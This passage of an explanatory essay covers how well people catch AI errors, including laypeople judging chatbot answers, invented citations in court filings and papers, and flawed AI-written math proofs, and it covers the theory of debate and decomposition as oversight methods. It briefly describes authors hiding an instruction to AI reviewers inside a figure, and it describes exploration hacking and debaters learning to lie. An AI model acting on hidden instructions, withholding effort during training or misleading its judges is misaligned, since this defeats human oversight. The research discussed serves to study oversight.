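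The figures come from only four people per task. Each group originally had five, but the researchers excluded one person from each who did very well unaided (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the reading questions), because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. The help also made people very confident. On 84 of the exam questions, the group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

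A person can beat the model by a wide margin without checking any of its claims, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the person caught its errors. Suppose that participants knew the answers to some exam questions and guessed the rest at random. To score 57% on four-option questions, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. Now suppose that they kept those answers and copied the chatbot's on the remaining 57% of questions. Asked directly, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the chatbot was right 57% of the time. At that accuracy, the copied answers would add about 33 points, for a total of about 76%, which is almost exactly what the participants scored with help. This calculation is rough and probably overstates what the strategy would score, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

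In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this explanation in the transcripts of Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat with a stronger model gave the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

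The message counts alone are weak evidence, because people ask more about harder questions, and they do not show that questioning the model made anyone less accurate. The reading questions showed no such pattern, and participants scored 77% on them, higher than the 72% the calculation above gives. They could compare the chatbot's claims with the story, so some probably did catch errors.

The deferring strategy stops working as models improve. It helps only on questions that the person can answer and the model cannot, and there are fewer of these when the model is better.

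Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment to see what people can do without such knowledge, using questions that few participants could answer alone. The 192 participants got four two-option questions each: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 freely, and the researchers recommended the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half of them first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

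The model answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. People who also saw the two arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Their overall accuracy was also not significantly higher than that of the people who saw no arguments.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail to work out how often participants caught the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation, and in 40 others the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies.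 Questioning the model therefore exposed its error in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

The method may work less well on other models. Looking for contradictions helps when a model contradicts itself, but the RLHF in Wen's experiment made arguments for wrong answers more consistent. The participants also spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not consult outside sources.

### Twenty minutes of web research

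In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave judges more time and an independent way to check answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer, with reasoning, by a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

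Half the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, after translating an English sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, the model suggested looking up the two competing verbs.

The research questions did not help. People who had them scored 73% and people who did not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. Part of the problem was that the help was often poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and even among those it had marked as high priority, only 55% were.

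Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, even when it was wrong, and more confident again after 20 minutes of research. Across all questions, the research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option, but when the model was wrong, it made them, on average, even more confident in the wrong answer.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. When they found nothing against the model's answer, many counted that as support for it. One wrote about a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another said they had not come close to an answer and leaned towards the model's because it was usually right.

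Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two are hard to separate in this experiment because the belief participants went on to confirm was that the machine was right.

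It can be reasonable to become more confident after a search that finds no problem, if such a search would probably have found one. But this should not happen on average when the answer is wrong. For a judge who weighs the evidence correctly, the average change in the log-odds of a false claim is

Σ P(e | false) × log [P(e | true) / P(e | false)],

which is never positive. Some individual searches will mislead such a judge, but over many false claims the judge's log-odds will fall or stay the same. The participants' log-odds rose, so they seem to have overestimated how much an uneventful search was worth.

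Two other explanations remain possible. The experiment had only 12 questions with wrong answers, and the evidence available on those questions may happen to be misleading. GPT-4 learned from the web, so the pages a layperson finds may contain the same mistake or oversimplified rule. Randomly showing people one answer or the other before they did their research would help separate these effects from bias.

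### Missing knowledge, too little time, and deference

People accept wrong answers in all of these experiments, but for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

Time is the main obstacle on the reading questions, since the answer is in the text and no special knowledge is needed. Bowman's participants scored 49% with five minutes per question, while the published estimate for people without a time limit is about 94%. Wen's judges had three minutes. A debater or an assistant could help such a judge by pointing to the right passage, but a longer deadline could also help. Wen's false acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of how careful readers would perform, although they may be good evidence of how raters perform when they produce training data quickly.

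Lack of knowledge is harder to fix. A person who has never studied evidence law may not recognise the rule that settles a question even when it is on the screen. In the second half of the main experiment, Recchia's participants could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Still, some people could find the knowledge they needed by searching. Recchia and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to ten people who could search the web but never saw the model's answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the people with AI help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%.

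The ten people who saw the model's answer but got no research questions also provide the best evidence about deference. Anyone who always copied the model would score exactly 75%. This group's scores clustered around 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 12 points for the people who worked alone. Seeing the model's answer probably raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones. However, Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, so its members may have differed in other ways, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

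Recchia's participants deferred to the AI even when they were paid for accuracy. In the second half of the main experiment, they got a $15 bonus for most questions they answered correctly, and they still became more confident in wrong answers after research. This happened even though they had given their own probabilities first. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people and AI systems made worse decisions together when the person saw the system's answer before trying the problem. But on a question about surgery or Lojban, a layperson's first answer may be little more than a guess, which gives them little reason to stick to it when a usually reliable model gives a different answer.

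Whether a person adds anything therefore depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with many kinds of AI systems. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone. The review covers experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and found no clear effect in either direction among those from 2022 and 2023. Its findings may therefore not apply to current chatbots.

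Experts should have an advantage because they have the knowledge that Recchia's participants lacked, but they still miss many errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. Studies like Recchia's tested laypeople, so they cannot show how much of the experts' failure comes from haste and how much from deference. The experiments on laypeople also used old models, from 2022 and 2023. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes gives users better reasons to trust it and fewer chances to practise noticing its errors.

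## False AI output that passed professional review

The participants in these experiments knew they were judging AI answers and that some would be wrong. Lawyers, peer reviewers and mathematicians often work without that warning. Looking up a citation would have exposed some of the errors they let through, while others took an expert to find.

### Court filings

Errors in court filings are unusually well documented because a lawyer signs the filing, the other side has a reason to attack it, and the judge may explain the ruling in writing. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT instead.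 Their submission cited at least six nonexistent decisions and included invented quotations from them.

The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the citations instead of correcting them. Searching a legal database for the case names would have exposed the problem in minutes. Asking ChatGPT for copies could not verify the decisions, because it could write a copy whether or not the decision existed.

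A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake three years later, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. He had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a brief, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the motion.

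Large organisations with many lawyers make these errors too. According to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April for about three dozen errors, some of which it described as clerical. In Michigan, a lawyer for the US Department of Justice cited an appeals court case that did not exist, which a search would have revealed. The chief judge wrote that generative AI had probably produced the citation.

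Charlotin's database had reached 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Many of these cases involve no professional. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. The database gives the date of each ruling but not of the filing, so it does not show how long a false citation usually stands.

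LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 errors by type. Invented cases made up 53%, and searching for the case name exposes those. Another 20% were false quotations from judges, which a reader can catch by searching the text of the decision. Another 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed. Searching for the name is misleading for these because it confirms that the case exists, so someone has to read the decision and understand what it held.

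In many of these cases nobody checked the AI's output, whereas participants in the experiments weighed it and came to a wrong conclusion. Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up. Professional rules already require this. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers have to read the cases they cite, whatever tool found them.

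### References in peer-reviewed papers

Peer reviewers are experts in a paper's subject, but they focus on its argument and may never open the works it cites. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited works that do not exist. These papers, 1% of the total, passed review even though NeurIPS authors and reviewers know better than most people that language models invent references.

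*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. A few were from 2024, so their false references may have gone uncorrected for more than a year.

An invented reference can pass a quick search if part of it is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, gives an example with the title and venue of a real paper but entirely wrong authors. The listed authors are all prominent in the field, which makes the reference more believable to an expert. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 invented ones in 14 papers.

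Some authors have also tried to influence reviewers who let a chatbot do the review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published biomechanics paper whose figure contained an instruction to AI reviewers in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper after an outside investigator found the text.

Retraction Watch also followed two cases in which errors went uncorrected for months. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial on November 12, after the editors could not explain the errors. Invented references are a common sign of AI use, but nobody has established that AI produced these errors.

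In the other case, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a high school student's paper about biased algorithms in health care in September 2025. The student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified them. The journal retracted the paper the following May because some of the references did not exist. It also found that the peer review had been manipulated, so the case is weaker evidence of what an honest reviewer would have missed.

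A reviewer may also notice a problem without stopping publication. In 2024 a biology journal published a paper with AI-generated figures that included nonsense labels and a rat with enormous genitals. Vice's *Study Featuring AI-Generated Giant Rat Penis Retracted, Journal Apologizes* reports that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the paper anyway. Readers spotted the errors within days. Better detection would not have helped, since the reviewer had already objected.

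### Errors that a lookup does not expose

A reviewer can look up only what a text mentions. Doctors increasingly use AI tools to draft notes on their consultations, and a Yale study described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* found that these drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Every sentence in such a note may be true, and only someone who remembers the consultation or has a recording of it can tell what is missing.

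Errors in mathematical proofs are harder to catch, because finding one can take days of expert work even when everything the reader needs is on the page. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI warned that proofs that had not been formally checked might contain errors.

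A formal check means rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. About 42% of the main results had a formal check, according to the repository's own description, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. For the others, readers had to follow the argument themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript is dated September 18, so its error had probably been there for almost three weeks, though it was public for only a day. A sign error is easy to confirm once someone points to the line, but finding it requires someone who can follow the whole argument. OpenAI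 also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and others to clarify an assumption or replace an outdated citation.

Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI's own review did catch the error, but only a day after publication. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on November 29, but its account drew largely on reports from October.

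Checking the rest is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

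Bad writing makes AI output harder to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. That may be a sensible use of an editor's time, but the editor would also throw away a correct proof written this badly. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was right without a trusted verdict on that result.

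### When the code is right and the description is wrong

Formal checking removes much of this work. A reader who trusts Lean only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, without following the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the proof. But comparing the formal statement with the paper's claim still takes an expert, and it can fail.

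On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Lean had accepted the code, which made the paper look verified. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code and the paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so Lean's check does not cover the written proof at that step.

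The result may still be true despite the mismatch. Hansen thinks the code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The description of the code was wrong, and a search engine could not have revealed this. Someone had to read the paper and the code side by side and understand both. Reviewers of ordinary software face a similar problem when a program passes its tests but doesn't do what its documentation claims, although the mathematics here is far more specialised.

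OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. In October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This may stop a false proof from circulating, but it also prevents other experts from checking the proof for errors.

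### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Somebody eventually caught the errors in all of these cases. Measuring how often professionals miss false AI output would also require counting the false outputs they stopped. At NeurIPS, for example, reviewers missed invented references in 53 papers. That would be half of the affected papers if they had caught invented references in another 53, but a tenth if they had caught them in 477. The figure of 53 is consistent with either rate, and some reviewers may never have looked at the references.

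The court database also leaves out many errors that somebody caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to find online.

This makes trends hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months. According to the article, better detection was probably not the reason, since it should also have turned up more cases from earlier years. But courts have little reason to recheck filings in closed cases, so greater vigilance would mostly reveal recent cases. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reported that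 the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

Audits of published papers are better evidence because the researchers know how many papers they checked. Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, and Retraction Watch reports that one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. These rates cover only one kind of error in papers that were published, so they don't show what share of such errors reviewers caught. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, but those rates don't show how many of the errors lawyers catch.

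Such audits are possible because software can check millions of references against catalogues. No comparable method exists for finding a misread precedent or a subtle gap in a proof, so field evidence probably overstates the share of errors that a lookup would expose. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts in its release (2.4%) in the first days. That percentage depends on how many of the other 705 manuscripts an expert has read closely, which is unknown. Some of the 17 needed only minor corrections.

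## The theory of decomposition and debate

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscript was hard to find but easy to confirm once someone had pointed to the line. Decomposition and debate are both meant to turn a hard judgment into easy checks like that one. In decomposition, people or models work through all the smaller questions that the hard one depends on, whereas in a debate an opponent picks out the question that matters.

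### A tree of smaller questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains decomposition with the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can reliably judge the designs at a glance, and seeing how one works in practice takes about ten years. Instead, someone splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. They then split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs.

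The result is a tree with the original question at the top. The questions at the bottom, called leaves, are each small enough for one person to answer. Someone then combines the answers level by level until they answer the original question. Combining them takes facts and also value judgments, such as how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people who each see only a small piece of a hard problem can solve it together. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, but you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the second level alone has 10,000 people. Ought left open which tasks could not be solved this way.

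Nobody can hire 10,000 assistants for every question, so Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to replace them. A person receives a question and writes subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the person's final answer directly, so nobody needs to know the answer to a hard question in advance. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which it learns in turn. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person's time.

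The method worked on five artificial problems. In one, a table mapped each of 64 items to another item, and the model had to work out where an item would end up after, for example, 40 steps. That question splits into two easier ones: where do 20 steps lead, and where do 20 more steps lead from there? On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

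In a related method called recursive reward modelling, already trained agents help people give the feedback that trains the next agent on harder tasks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes it.

### How errors add up

A large tree has many places where an answer can be wrong. Suppose each question splits into three, four times over. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 leaves. If each leaf has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 81 answers are right is

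0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

So even with 99% accuracy on every small question, a mistake somewhere is more likely than not. People can also make mistakes when they combine answers. This tree has 40 steps where someone combines three answers into one, and if each of those is also 99% reliable, the chance that everything is right drops to about 30%. An online textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a smaller example, in which ten decisions that each have a 1% failure rate produce a combined failure rate of 9.6%.

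One wrong leaf does not always make the final answer wrong. For example, a small error in a maintenance estimate probably won't change which transit design is cheaper. But one false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. The 44% therefore applies to arguments in which every step has to hold.

If three people answer each leaf and the majority decides, the error rate per leaf falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 81 majority answers are right about 98% of the time. This calculation again assumes independent errors, but a plausible falsehood that fools one layperson will often fool two others, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

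### Questions that may not split

Some tasks may need one person to understand several difficult things at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked Christiano to imagine smart workers who know only arithmetic at first, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working after that day. Yudkowsky didn't see how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus, unless they mechanically carried out a program that none of them understood. In that case, he argued, their good intentions would not carry over to the whole system, because no worker could tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill. Errors seem to pose the same problem, since workers who don't understand a method can't tell whether it is sound.

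Christiano replied that they disagreed about the "decomposability of cognitive work" and should look for simple tasks on which to test it. The example shows that giving people more assistants is different from giving one person more time to learn, though it does not prove that such a task cannot be split.

Splitting a question can also remove useful context. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. It got 86.0% of multiple-choice questions right when it reasoned through each one in a single pass, but 81.8% when it answered subquestions in isolation. However, misleading cues added to the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.3 points with single-pass reasoning and by only 3.6 points with isolated subquestions, which usually left the cues out.

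Weighing evidence is another difficult case. Suppose three studies support a conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same questionable test, it could be as high as 10%. Someone could check each study separately, find that it reports its results and their uncertainty correctly, and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good solution to this problem.

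### A debate, move by move

In iterated amplification, a person, or a model that imitates one, has to think of the right subquestions. If nobody asks the one that would expose an error, the error stays in the answer. In a debate, an opponent who may know much more than the judge has a reason to look for the error. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking questions down (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*).

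*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original debate game. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In training, both debaters can be copies of the same model, which learns from wins and losses as Go programs do by playing against themselves. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

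For an example, take a claim that Google's chatbot Bard made in February 2023, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Here is an invented debate about it, in which Bob's facts are real:

1. Alice says that the claim is true, and Bob says that it is false.
2. Alice gives three reasons. Webb has photographed such a planet, the picture shows the planet itself and not just its effect on a star, and no telescope had done this before.
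3. Bob accepts the first two reasons and disputes the third. He says that the Very Large Telescope in Chile photographed a planet called 2M1207b in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch.
4. Alice replies that the object in the 2004 picture was a distant star that happened to lie in the same direction.
5. Bob says that later pictures showed the object moving across the sky together with its companion, which an unrelated background star would not do. He quotes the observatory's announcement.
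6. Alice has no answer to this. The judge only has to check that the quotation is genuine and says what Bob claims.

A judge would probably have sided with Bob after his first objection, but might have switched to Alice after her reply. The debate therefore continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A debater who drops a disputed point and tries a new argument loses. This rule would be odd in a conversation between people learning from each other, but it keeps the debate short, and the theory assumes that both sides use their best arguments from the start.

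### Following one branch

Each of Alice's reasons could rest on three more, and each of those on three more again. Going down four levels would give the same 81 leaves as before. But Bob disputes only one reason at each level, so the judge follows a single path down the tree and makes at most one ruling per level. If each ruling is right 99% of the time, all four are right with probability

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96,

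compared with 44% for a judge who has to get every leaf right. Often the judge rules only on the last point in dispute, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and then a single ruling decides the result.

This works only if an honest debater can point to the flaw. If Bob had never heard of the 2004 picture, he might have had nothing to dispute, and the judge might well have accepted Alice's answer. If honest opponents found the flaw in 80% of false answers and the judge accepted the rest, the judge would reject only about 77% of false answers (0.8 × 0.96), despite being 99% reliable on each ruling. The 96% figure also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, but a dishonest debater would try to steer the debate towards a point the judge is likely to get wrong.

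Debate has another advantage when there are many possible answers. To find the best of 1,000 vacation destinations by comparing pairs, a decomposition needs a tree about ten levels deep. In a debate, Alice names one destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. The judge compares only those two, although Bob needs to know about the other 998.

### What an ideal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Polynomial time is a rough mathematical stand-in for what is practical to compute.

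Suppose first that the judge checks an argument from a single adviser, such as the two factors that prove 8,051 is not prime. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly like this. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some argument *x* that the judge H accepts.

Other questions seem to have no short proof. A proof that the first player can force a win in a long board game might have to list a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. But if two perfect players play the game once, a beginner who knows the rules can see who won without understanding why the moves were good.

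A debate with many turns has the same structure. The answer is yes if Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her case:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Here ∀ means "for every". By a standard theorem, any question in the class PSPACE can be put in this form. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks a single argument can settle only questions in NP. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this.

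Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can check a result that would take far too long to compute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100. There are 25, but she has counted 91, which many people would take for a prime. Bob challenges her, so she has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range, and they continue:

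| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks Alice's additions and then a single number, which is 7 × 13. A debate about the primes up to a billion would need only about 30 rounds of halving.

But Bob needs to know the true count in every range Alice might split, and no real system could work this out for very large ranges. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumes an honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

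Later work reduced what the judge has to read. In one method from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step, and the step's two inputs. For a computation with about a million simple logical steps, that comes to 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

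This result applies to computations in which everyone agrees on what counts as a correct step. A step in a legal or medical argument is rarely that clear. Buhl and colleagues also consider it an open question whether debate works when the debaters have realistic limits on computation.

### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels of its strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four.

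In the debate, both players could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The players were search programs meant to approximate perfect play. Before each move, they explored 10,000 possible continuations and could test them on the judge.

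| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the last column, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one. In the second-to-last column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest player did much better when the liar had to commit, as the theory predicts, because the liar could not switch to another false digit to fit the pixels already revealed.

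The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% should be read cautiously, because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. Irving and colleagues partly compensated for this by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and giving the liar the win if any of them succeeded. The version without commitment allows a fairer comparison with random pixels, and its gains were 15.0 and 11.5 points. The experiment also didn't compare debate with a single adviser. An honest adviser who chose all six pixels would probably have done better than the debate, and a dishonest one much worse.

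When the committed liar won, it was usually by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the strokes. The best rebuttal to "this is an 8" would be a blank spot where an 8 has a line, but the rules did not let the honest player show one to the judge.

### Whether lies are easier to refute than to tell

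Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which two people describe a photograph to a judge who can't see it. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a small rectangle she has drawn contains the cat's green eye. Bob claims that it shows a dog and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything said so far, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Each player can also reveal one pixel, so Alice can prove her point once they disagree about a specific spot. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal games, but they did not run a formal trial.

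The claim holds in general only if both debaters play close to optimally, because a lie that has a perfect rebuttal still wins if the opponent misses the rebuttal. Training may not produce debaters this good. Irving and colleagues describe one way it could go wrong, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so the first one to start lying again wins. Buhl and colleagues add the possibility of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good arguments during training, so that training never rewards them. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

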